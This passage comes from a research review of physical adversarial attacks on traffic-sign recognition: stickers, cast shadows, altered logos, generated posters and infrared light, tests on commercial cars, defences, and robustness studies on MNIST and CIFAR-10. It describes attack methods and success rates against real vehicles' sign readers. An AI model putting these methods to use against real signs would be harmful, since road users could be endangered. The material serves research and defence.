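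Lu and colleagues objected mainly to hand cropping in their reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' own images and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues give no rates because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

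They argued that no driving system has any use for a program that reads neatly cropped signs, and that a detector is harder to fool for several reasons:

- Cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it to 32×32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the classifier never faces the range of views that the attack claims to survive.
- A detector rarely places its box exactly around the sign, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time.
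- Each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64×64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers received, so an attacker may have to change more of them.
- A detector also sees the surroundings, which may help it recognise the sign.

The random crops partly answer the first two points, since the stickers still caused errors when the box moved. Lu and colleagues' test on detectors, however, tested only transfer to very different networks, because Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the stickers for two small classifiers. Even if those stickers fail to transfer, an attacker who optimises new ones for YOLO may still succeed.

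Lu and colleagues had claimed only that nobody had shown detectors to be vulnerable. Two months later, three of them, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which presented physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the perturbations were large. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended RP2 to detectors. It found the original perturbations too weak and described new posters and stickers that make a detector ignore a stop sign, as well as stickers that make it see one where none exists. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with visibly patterned stop signs, and acknowledged that people would probably notice the patterns but not mistake the sign.

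The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that these changes are hard to hide because a camera has to pick them up from a distance and because any addition stands out on the plain, uniform design of most signs.

Much of the dispute arose because the two groups tested different things. Eykholt and colleagues showed that one sticker pattern can fool a known classifier on cropped signs from many positions, and Lu and colleagues' experiments do not contradict that. Lu and colleagues were right that the 2017 stickers did not fool standard detectors and that ordinary perturbations often fail when the view changes. Their broader claim, that changing distance and angle makes physical attacks harmless, was wrong. As late as 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* called these road signs no current danger to detectors, which is true of the original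 stickers but not of patterns designed to fool a detector.

### Signs made from logos and blank discs

*DARTS* used a program instead of hand cropping. The program looked for circles in each video frame, cut them out, resized them to 32×32 pixels and passed them to a GTSRB classifier with 98.50% accuracy on clean images. The circle detector is much simpler than YOLO and finds only round signs.

They also altered images that are not traffic signs, such as logos. A GTSRB classifier has 43 classes, none of which means "not a sign", so it labels every image as some sign. Its label for an ordinary logo usually has low confidence and changes with the view, so a driving system can discard it. The attack makes the label stable and confident. Like Schott and colleagues' noise images, an altered logo has no correct label, but a classifier that labels it a speed limit sign could still cause trouble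 on a road.

The team altered seven logos, making 20 versions of each, one for each target sign. The classifier read the altered image file as the target in 85.71% of the 140 attempts, and it also read 65.07% of the randomly transformed copies as the target. For 22 high-resolution pictures of real traffic signs, the rates were 54.34% and 36.65%. A third attack added colour to a blank disc inside shapes such as hearts, stars or the words "Hello, World!", with no limit on the size of the change inside the shape.

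For the road test, they picked two signs of each kind that had done well in simulation, printed them 30 inches (76 cm) wide and mounted them on a pole. A car drove towards each sign three times at 16 km/h, starting about 25 metres away. The success rate is the share of frames given the target label among those in which the program detected the sign.

| Starting image | Known classifier, average of two signs | Second classifier, better sign only |
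|---|---|---|
| Real traffic sign | 92.82% | 96.68% |
| Logo | 52.50% | 32.73% |
| Blank disc | 96.51% | 97.71% |

The second column is a black-box test, because the team ran the same videos through a second GTSRB classifier that it had not used to make the signs. Like the earlier substitute-model attack on GTSRB, the test relies on transfer. Despite the column's high rates, most examples did not transfer when tested as digital images. Only six of the 180 blank-disc examples (3.33%) and 7.14% of the altered traffic signs fooled the second classifier. The road test shows that an attacker can find a sign that transfers, which may be enough if the attacker needs only one.

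Adversarial training with FGSM lowered the success rate of attacks made directly on the image file from 54.34% to 2.53% for the high-resolution traffic signs and from 85.71% to 11.42% for logos. *DARTS* calls the defence very effective for traffic signs, but its appendix reports that 36.35% of attacks on ordinary GTSRB test images still succeeded.

The team's last attack needs no knowledge of the classifier. It uses lenticular printing, as in postcards whose picture changes when you tilt them, to show one sign to a driver and another to a camera mounted at a different height. The three test signs worked indoors with a phone camera. Adversarial training cannot help, because the classifier correctly identifies the sign in the camera's image.

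### Shadows

An attacker has to touch a sign to put a sticker on it, and the sticker stays there as evidence. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put a dotted sticker on the camera lens instead. In *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong, Liu and colleagues cast a triangular shadow on the sign, which people are unlikely to find odd.

They simulated a shadow by multiplying the lightness of every pixel inside the triangle by a number k and leaving the colour unchanged. A smaller k means a darker shadow. In 400 photographs of real shadows, k averaged 0.43, so they used that value for their main results. The attacker chooses only where to put the triangle's three corners.

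The search is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts with a set of candidate triangles and repeatedly moves each one towards the best position it has reached so far and the best that any triangle has reached. The search stops when the label changes, and can restart up to four times if it fails.

| Lightness k | GTSRB success rate | LISA success rate | Average queries per success on GTSRB |
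|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97.37% | 100% | 98 |
| 0.43 | 90.47% | 98.23% | 127 |
| 0.70 | 66.73% | 72.71% | 343 |

These rates are for untargeted attacks on all the test images except dark or already shaded ones, which Zhong and colleagues removed. Clean accuracy was at least 99%, so few of the errors can have existed before the shadows were added. The rates overstate what one real shadow could do, because the search picks a new triangle for every image. GTSRB shows each physical sign in 30 frames, and a real shadow would have to work in most of them.

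Zhong and colleagues addressed this problem in their physical tests by optimising over several simulated views, including small errors in k. They then ran the search again to make the classifier give the same wrong label as often as possible. Outdoors, they shaded an American speed limit 25 sign with cardboard and filmed 220 frames while approaching it. The classifier misread every frame, 211 of them as speed limit 35. Indoors, they used a torch in a dark stairwell, and the classifier misread between 95% and 100% of 100 frames for each of four American signs. They cropped the outdoor frames by hand, as Eykholt and colleagues had done.

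Moving shadows on German signs were tested only in simulation. If the cardboard casting the shadow stays in place, the shadow moves with the sun, and the attacker can time it to reach the right position at 8:30 in the morning. One 30 sign was misread from 8:28:07 to 8:30:52, mostly as an 80. Across eight speed limit signs, the error lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes.

The attack needs one strong source of light. Training on images with random shadows weakens the attack but does not stop it. On GTSRB, this training reduced the attack's success rate from 90.47% to 74.43% and raised the average number of queries to 465, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

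### What a sign classifier leaves out

A GTSRB classifier labels a cropped picture of a sign, but a driving system must detect the sign first. An attacker may therefore have to fool both the detector and the classifier with the same pattern, or may only need to make the detector miss the sign.

A driving system can also combine frames, for example by taking a majority vote over all the frames recorded as the car approaches a sign. An attack that produces the same wrong label in 30% of the frames then fails, while one that does so in 85% succeeds. The vote therefore protects against Lu and colleagues' first prints, but not against Eykholt and colleagues' stickers if those stickers can fool the system's classifier. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) likewise found that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder, but that carefully made examples still succeed.

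A car may have other information that contradicts the label. Papernot and colleagues had mentioned maps of known stop signs, and *DARTS* adds GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Only the camera can read a sign, but the other inputs may show that a speed limit of 80 makes no sense on a particular street. The *DARTS* team left the study of simultaneous attacks on several of these systems to future work.

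*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down with far less effort than it takes to compute stickers. Signs also fall over in the wind, and some junctions are missing a stop sign they should have, so designers already need to build cars that can cope without one.

This is a good objection to the stop sign example, but a weaker one for speed limits. A car that misses a stop sign can still detect the junction and the traffic, whereas one that reads 80 instead of 30 has been given the wrong limit. People would also soon report a bag over a sign, but might leave a few stickers or a shadow alone for weeks. How much damage an altered sign could do depends on the rest of the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was an early test of such signs on a real car.

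## Stronger sign classifiers and cars on sale, 2023 to 2026

Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers on two small networks, one trained on LISA and one on GTSRB. Later papers kept attacking the same two networks with the same datasets, so a high success rate could have come from the attack, the network's design or the training images. The networks were also far simpler than the sign-recognition system in a car. From 2023 onwards, researchers tested a wider range of networks and began to compare several cars.

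### Separating the network from the dataset

In 2024 Pavlitska and colleagues trained eight network designs on both datasets. Attack papers usually use three of them: two from Eykholt and colleagues, and one with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to rotate, scale and crop the image before classification. The other five are general-purpose image classifiers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy, LISA | Clean accuracy, GTSRB |
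|---|---|---|---|
| Small standard network | 0.7 million | 99.71% | 98.13% |
| Large standard network | 16.6 million | 99.78% | 98.91% |
| Spatial-transformer network | 0.9 million | 99.85% | 99.43% |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 99.85% | 99.18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 99.71% | 98.36% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 million | 99.63% | 98.09% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.3 million | 99.27% | 96.06% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 99.34% | 98.73% |

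The team attacked each network with full knowledge of its weights and always aimed for one wrong class. An inconspicuous version kept the changes small and grey, like dirt or graffiti, and a visible version dropped most of those restrictions.

The first tests used image files, with one picture of a stop sign and one of a 30 speed limit sign. On LISA, the attack aimed to make classifiers label the stop sign as a speed limit of 45. The spatial-transformer network gave that label with 88.64% confidence under the inconspicuous attack and 99.99% under the visible one. ResNet18 and DenseNet also gave it, with confidence of only 30.88% and 35.41% under the inconspicuous attack but about 90% under the visible one. The inconspicuous attack also worked on EfficientNet. Both attacks failed on MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2.

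Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose networks are much less vulnerable, and recommend testing new attacks on a wider range of network designs. The recommendation is sound, but the comparison is small. The attack used the same settings for every network, so a failed attack may only mean that the settings did not suit that network. Some of the GTSRB networks also misclassified the unaltered pictures, despite test scores of at least 96%, so their results on the altered pictures are hard to interpret.

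For the physical test, the team printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the three standard designs this way, so they did not measure how the general-purpose networks handle printed signs. The table shows how often each network gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Design | Training data | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
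| Small standard network | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| Large standard network | LISA | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| Spatial-transformer network | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| Small standard network | GTSRB | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| Large standard network | GTSRB | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Spatial-transformer network | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

The small network, the usual target in LISA experiments, failed every time when trained on LISA, but when trained on GTSRB it rarely failed under the inconspicuous attack. The training images therefore explain much of its reputation for being easy to fool. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that the cause is LISA's smaller size. The two datasets also differ in their number of classes, and the attacks used different target labels because GTSRB has no 45 speed limit sign.

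The spatial-transformer network shows the opposite pattern, with no successful attacks on LISA and a 100% success rate for the visible attack on GTSRB. The perturbations used against it on LISA were almost invisible, so the printer or camera may have lost them. The paper's text says that attacks on this design worked in three of four printed cases, but its table shows one of four. With so few printed signs, one unusually good or bad perturbation can determine a whole row of the table.

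### Thirty combinations on four cars

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) took well-known attacks that hide stop signs and tested them on a complete driving system instead of a detector alone. None of these attacks made the vehicle break a traffic rule. A new attack that accounted for the rest of the system raised the violation rate by around 70%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tested cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four cars and, to protect the manufacturers, say only that these are among five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limit signs, and one recognizes both.

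Car makers do not publish their networks, so Wang and colleagues relied on attacks transferring from other networks. They chose three that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. All three use stickers to make a detector miss a sign. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original target networks, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%).

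The researchers developed each attack using two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The detectors were trained to recognize stop signs using COCO, a general collection of photographs, and speed limit signs using ARTS, a collection of American road signs. None of the training data came from GTSRB, so the results apply to GTSRB attacks only by analogy.

The team put up a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park and drove each car towards it at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The five pairings of a car with a sign it can read, the three attacks and the two substitutes make 30 combinations, and the team ran each three times.

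| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Speed limit 25 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Speed limit 25 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | Speed limit 25 | 0 of 6 |

The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The two combinations that worked, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. FTE had the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had also reported fooling a car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars in this test. Transfer rates between research detectors were evidently a poor guide to which cars an attack would fool.

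Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% may come from the scoring, since earlier papers usually counted the frames in which an attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted whole passes. Another weakness is that they ran each combination only three times. Because the three runs always agreed, the team argues that it cannot calculate statistical significance for any one combination. But an attack that hides a sign on half of all passes has a one in eight chance of failing all three runs, so some of the 28 failures could be attacks that work fairly often.

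Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. They count every car from five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand is Toyota, the other four account for only about 19% by the same calculation, and even that figure holds only if every model of a brand reads signs the same way.

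### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think that the attacks did badly partly because many cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had stood. In every run, three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there until they had passed its position, while Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object for no more than about three seconds after it was last detected.

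With a memory of this kind, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. One who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign on its way past:

- An attack that hides a real sign with 90% probability each time succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or in about 35% of passes.
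- An attack that fakes a sign with only 10% probability each time succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or in about 65% of passes.

The hiding attack looks nine times better than the faking attack when judged frame by frame, but does only about half as well over a whole pass.

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general score. If the car can detect the sign over a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to register a sign, it has m = d/(v·t) chances. With success probabilities f₁ to f_m, the score for a whole pass is

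f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m for hiding, and 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m) for faking.

Hiding attacks are therefore more likely to succeed against a faster car, which has less time to detect the sign. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph but in less than four seconds at 30 mph. If it has one chance per second to detect the sign, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability each time will succeed in about 10% of passes at the lower speed and about 66% at the higher one. The slow test on the roof may have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

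The formulas also assume that the ten chances are independent, but nearby frames of the same sign are not. A pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it again a moment later. If all ten chances had the same outcome, the two success rates would return to the single-chance values of 90% and 10%. The true values should lie between the single-chance and independent figures, which means between 35% and 90% for the first rate and between 10% and 65% for the second.

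Wang and colleagues applied the score to printed stop signs and research detectors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and registration times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Known detector, average over distances | Known detector, whole pass | Six other detectors, average over distances | Six other detectors, whole pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
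| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's results show why an average can mislead. Against the known detector, the attack worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with a memory would detect the sign and remember it. SIB also has a version that fakes a stop sign. It scores 87.6% for a whole pass against the known detector and 64.2% against the others. These scores were calculated for research detectors with an assumed memory, and the team did not run the faking attacks on the cars.

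The car tests give little evidence that memory is the main reason the attacks failed. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it has no memory, and the only car on which any attack succeeded has memory. Differences between the cars' networks and the substitutes could explain the results just as well. Memory makes hiding a sign harder in principle, but nobody has measured how much of the 6.67% figure it accounts for.

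The team also did not test stickers that make a car confuse one sign with another, such as Eykholt and colleagues' original ones. Their success would depend on what the car does when a later reading of the same sign differs from the first. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If the newest reading replaces the old one, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work from close up.

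### False signs on two cars

The prediction that making a detector see a false sign is easier than hiding a real one got some support in late 2025. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made posters with a text-to-image model, a program that produces pictures from written descriptions. The posters resemble street art or advertising, but detectors identify them as traffic signs. Like the altered logos in *DARTS*, they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

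The team drove two cars from unnamed leading brands past posters that imitated a Chinese 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed posters directly ahead or to the side and made ten passes in each arrangement, clearing the car's memory between passes. A passenger watching the displays saw the false sign in 97% of passes.

This is a much higher rate than Wang and colleagues found for hidden signs. But the two experiments used different signs and attacks, and probably different cars, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of memory. They are also not fully independent, since Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both. Ma and colleagues give only an overall rate, not separate rates for each car, sign or position. They also do not report a control with a crude drawing of the same sign, which would have shown how much the optimisation added. They acknowledge that two cars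 and two sign types may not represent others.

On the research detectors, the posters worked in 83.3% of video frames overall, from distances of up to 30 metres. The stop sign poster worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. The team made this poster using YOLO v5, and in a daytime test it also worked on six other detectors, at average rates from 64% (YOLO v4) to 100% (Faster R-CNN).

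A car that displays a false sign does not necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a driving simulator, where their stop sign poster made the car stop in all ten runs and three earlier posters never did. One of those three came from SIB, whose faking attack scores 87.6% for a whole pass in Wang and colleagues' calculation. The simulated car detected that poster too late to react. A single detection may be enough to display a sign on the dashboard, but it changes how the car drives only if it comes early enough.

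The team also asked 121 people about the images. Only 21% thought the new poster showed a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign, so most people disagreed with the detectors. The claim that the posters are inconspicuous has weaker support, because only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. In a separate test with 100 people, removing the lettering lowered people's recognition of a stop sign to 19%, while the detector still reported one in 82% of the images. The detector relied more on shape and colour, and Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to rely more on text.

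The attack still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time against three existing programs that find and remove adversarial patches. The program that lowered the rate to 44% also left the sign reader detecting only 4% of ordinary signs, which would make it useless.

### Infrared light and stickers at the edge

Other teams looked for changes that drivers would not notice. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put stickers around the edge of a sign, because earlier stickers often covered the number or arrow that drivers look at first. They attacked four networks using the TSRD dataset, which is separate from GTSRB, and report success rates of up to 90%. They also photographed printed versions from several distances and angles.

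In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors can detect. They mounted a small rotating display in front of real signs and filmed it for 30 seconds at each of four distances. Two modern networks trained on GTSRB, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, classified the frames. The table gives the range of error rates for this untargeted attack over two light patterns with the largest display, which was 30 cm across.

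| Sign | Network | At 5 m | At 10 to 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ResNet-50 | 99.70–100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt | 40.69–91.28% | 77.84–100% |
| 30 km/h | ResNet-50 | 3.34–16.69% | 56.01–100% |
| 30 km/h | ConvNeXt | 2.12–4.05% | 41.12–100% |

With the lights off and the display still rotating, both networks classified every frame correctly, so the light caused the errors. The results show that a larger, newer classifier is not necessarily safe. But 30 cm of light covers much of a speed limit sign, and the display does not work in bright daylight, when the camera's exposure is too short to capture the whole pattern. The camera had no infrared filter, which Kühr and colleagues propose as a defence, and they did not test a commercial vehicle.

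It is still unclear whether a car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with the newest one. The low error rates for the 30 sign at 5 metres make this more important, because a car that updates its reading might correct an earlier mistake in the last few metres, while one that doesn't could carry the wrong limit past the sign.

### Training against stickers

Two defences from 2026 show progress, but their tests are still far from real road conditions. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a larger model trained on images and text to help train a sign classifier. The physical test used two printed bars, made with the RP2 attack, that covered about 19% of a real speed limit 35 sign. Four networks classified photographs taken from four distances. They classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training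 and in 12 of 16 with the new training.

All 16 cases involve the same sign, and the longest distance was 4.58 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in about a third of a second. The bars were also made using other networks, so the result measures resistance to attacks transferred from those networks. An attacker who knew the defended network's weights might do better, and the paper leaves that test to future work.

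*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses a proof, rather than a test against one attack, to show when a sticker cannot change a classifier's answer. It builds on PatchCleanser, a method that covers different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one cover hides the sticker. If the classifier still gives the right label wherever the covers are, no sticker of the permitted size can change the final answer. Ordinary sign classifiers do badly at this because a cover over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the number. Training with covered images raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy on GTSRB, the share of images with both a correct label and a proof, from 4.8% to 60.0%.

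The proof lets the attacker use any colours in any position, which L∞ limits do not. But it applies only to a single square patch covering at most 2.4% of the image, far less than the two bars cover on the speed limit 35 sign. The 60.0% comes from only part of the GTSRB test set, and the paper leaves real stickers to future work.

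## Whether findings carry over to other images, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training protected digit classifiers far better than photograph classifiers, although the perturbations to the digits were almost ten times as large. A CIFAR-10 photograph has almost four times as many pixel values as an MNIST digit, its tones vary smoothly, and it shows an animal or a vehicle instead of a written symbol. Between 2018 and 2021, three teams tried to find out which of these differences matter, but none of their experiments used traffic signs.

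### The number of pixels

Networks for large photographs had been easier to fool than networks for small digits, so many researchers suspected that extra pixels helped the attacker. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by replacing every MNIST pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels, which enlarged the digits from 28×28 to 56×56. Each enlarged digit has 3,136 pixel values, slightly more than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both datasets have ten classes.

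Enlarging a digit adds no information, and Shafahi and colleagues proved that it makes the task neither easier nor harder to defend, provided that the limit on perturbation size grows in proportion. For example, doubling a digit's width and height turns each pixel into a 2×2 block. A classifier for large digits can then be used on small ones by enlarging them first. If a perturbation of L2 length 1.5 fools this combination, the attacker can fool the large-digit classifier directly by copying each pixel's change to all four pixels of its block. Copying doubles the perturbation's length to 3, because √(4δ²) = 2δ, but the L2 length of the digit also doubles. A similar argument works in the other direction.

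In the experiments, ordinary networks did become much easier to fool as the digits grew. After adversarial training, though, networks for 56×56 digits withstood perturbations about twice as long as networks for 28×28 digits did, and networks for 112×112 digits about twice as long again. The proof predicts this pattern for the best possible classifiers, so Shafahi and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' weakness to their training. (Papernot and colleagues were attacking ordinary networks when they credited the larger sign images with better transfer, so the extra pixels may have helped them after all.)

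The CIFAR-10 network was still far easier to fool than the one for enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training, though Shafahi and colleagues show this only in graphs. The two networks had almost the same number of inputs, so the number of pixels cannot explain the difference.

They suggest that the gap depends on how tightly the images of a class cluster together. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. Let U be the density of the class at its densest point, relative to a class spread evenly over all possible images. Then the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, or that have an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, is at least

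1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The paper prints −2πε² in the exponent, but the inequality it starts from gives −πε².)

If the images were pure noise, with every pixel value equally likely, U would be 1, and at least 99.3% of them would be vulnerable at ε = 1. Real digits are far more concentrated. If, for illustration, each pixel of a class stayed within one half of its range, U would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 13. Most digits are closer than that to their nearest neighbour of another class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, reports a median distance below 9.

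Neighbouring pixels are less alike in CIFAR-10 photographs than in MNIST digits, so Shafahi and colleagues infer that the CIFAR-10 classes are more spread out and harder to defend. This is plausible, but they concede that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. Their theorem also counts every change of label as an adversarial example, even when the perturbation has changed what the image shows.

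### The pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the tones of images while keeping their content. They begin with an invented example of two tasks that can both be done perfectly on unaltered images but differ greatly in how well they can withstand attack. Both tasks use random images of 784 pixels. In the first, the correct label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, and an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 can reverse the answer for 20% of the images. In the second, the label depends on the average of all the pixels, and the same attacker can reverse the answer for at least 96.8%, because the average of so many random pixels is nearly always close to 0.5.

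For the real experiment, they blurred the edges of MNIST digits to add grey, and increased the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs to push each value x towards 0 or 1:

x′ = ½ + ½·sign(2x − 1)·|2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level p = 2 leaves the photograph unchanged. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4, 0.83 at level 8 and 1 at the infinite level. Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version and tested them on that version. They measured robust accuracy with PGD at the usual perturbation limits, 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

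| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, moderate blur (5×5 pixels) | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, strongest blur (8×8 pixels) | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, reduced contrast (level 1) | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
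| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Up to level 16, clean accuracy on the photographs fell by two points, while robust accuracy rose by 36. Blurring the digits lowered robust accuracy by 12 points and barely changed clean accuracy. MNIST is therefore easy to defend in large part because its pixels are nearly black and white.

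The thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their digit network would also explain why the CIFAR-10 figures level off near 80%. At level 8, even the two values closest to the middle of the 0-to-255 scale, 127 and 128, are 0.125 from the midpoint on a 0-to-1 scale, four times as far as the attacker can move them. A network that rounded every value to 0 or 1 would therefore be immune to the attack. Rounding produces the images in the last row of the table, on which an ordinary network scores 80.3%.

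This calculation also shows that robust accuracy near 80% is attainable on the high-contrast photographs. The attack results alone could have overstated robustness, because Ding and colleagues used the same kind of attack for training and testing, and thresholds can hide gradients from PGD. For digits, they used Wong and Kolter's certified training to obtain a proven upper limit on error of 3.00% for rounded MNIST, compared with 37.70% for the original.

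Ding and colleagues considered two other explanations and rejected both. The first was that a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting the attack go outside the valid range made little difference. The second was that higher contrast moves the classes further apart, so they reduced the contrast of the rounded digits until the distance between classes matched that of moderately blurred ones. The attack still left 98.6% of the network's predictions unchanged on the rounded digits, compared with 91.3% on the blurred ones. However, reducing the contrast only turned 0 and 1 into about 0.09 and 0.91, so a threshold at 0.5 would still have worked. They say they have no definitive explanation.

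A dataset that is harder to classify can be easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, ordinary training gave 92.7% clean accuracy and adversarial training gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the same pictures to outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3% but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%. Making CIFAR-10 photographs brighter or darker also changed robust accuracy, while clean accuracy after ordinary training stayed almost constant. GTSRB contains signs ranging from dark to overexposed, so robust accuracy measured on it may depend partly on the lighting during filming.

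### The task

The remaining difference is what the classifier has to recognise. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts. They trained some networks to classify the digit in these blended images and others to classify the object. They used 20 networks for each combination of network design, images and task, and attacked them with FGSM at perturbation limits from 0 to 0.3.

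Their score is the average accuracy over that range divided by the clean accuracy. A network whose accuracy fell in a straight line from its clean value to zero at ε = 0.3 would score 0.5. Dividing by clean accuracy keeps a network from looking robust only because it was more accurate on clean images.

| Images and task | ResNet50 | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, name the digit | 0.57 | 0.31 |
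| Blend, name the digit | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Blend, name the object | 0.08 | 0.02 |

On the blended images, networks that named the digit scored several times higher than networks that named the object, so the task matters as well as the pixels. Kunhardt and his co-authors also conclude that the type of image matters, because the digit score fell by about half when a photograph was mixed in. That comparison is weaker evidence, because blending halves the contrast of the digit. The same ε is then twice as large relative to the ink, which alone could lower the score.

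The range of limits also extends high for photographs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so perturbations in about a third of the range could prevent a person from recognising the image too. In a blended image, the object probably becomes unrecognisable before the digit does, which would explain part of the difference between the tasks. FGSM is a weak attack, and the three researchers say that a stronger one might change the results.

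### Advice on testing defences

Carlini, Athalye and seven colleagues, including Goodfellow, Papernot and Mądry, wrote their guide because most proposed defences had soon turned out to be wrong or badly tested. Researchers also published only about one paper re-testing old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

The guide's main advice is to test a defence with attacks designed by someone who knows how it works and wants to break it. FGSM should never be the only attack, and at least one attack should need only the model's output labels. Allowing larger changes to the image should never lower the success rate, and with no limit on their size, every attack should eventually succeed. The guide also dismisses tests against an attacker who does not know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner, who had used such an attacker against the ten detection methods, now ask others not to cite that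 study in support of such tests.

Carlini and colleagues use MNIST to show that some claims of robustness cannot be true, such as doing better than random guessing at an L∞ limit of 0.5 or withstanding perturbations with an L2 norm above about 9 on most digits. They neither recommend MNIST nor advise against it.

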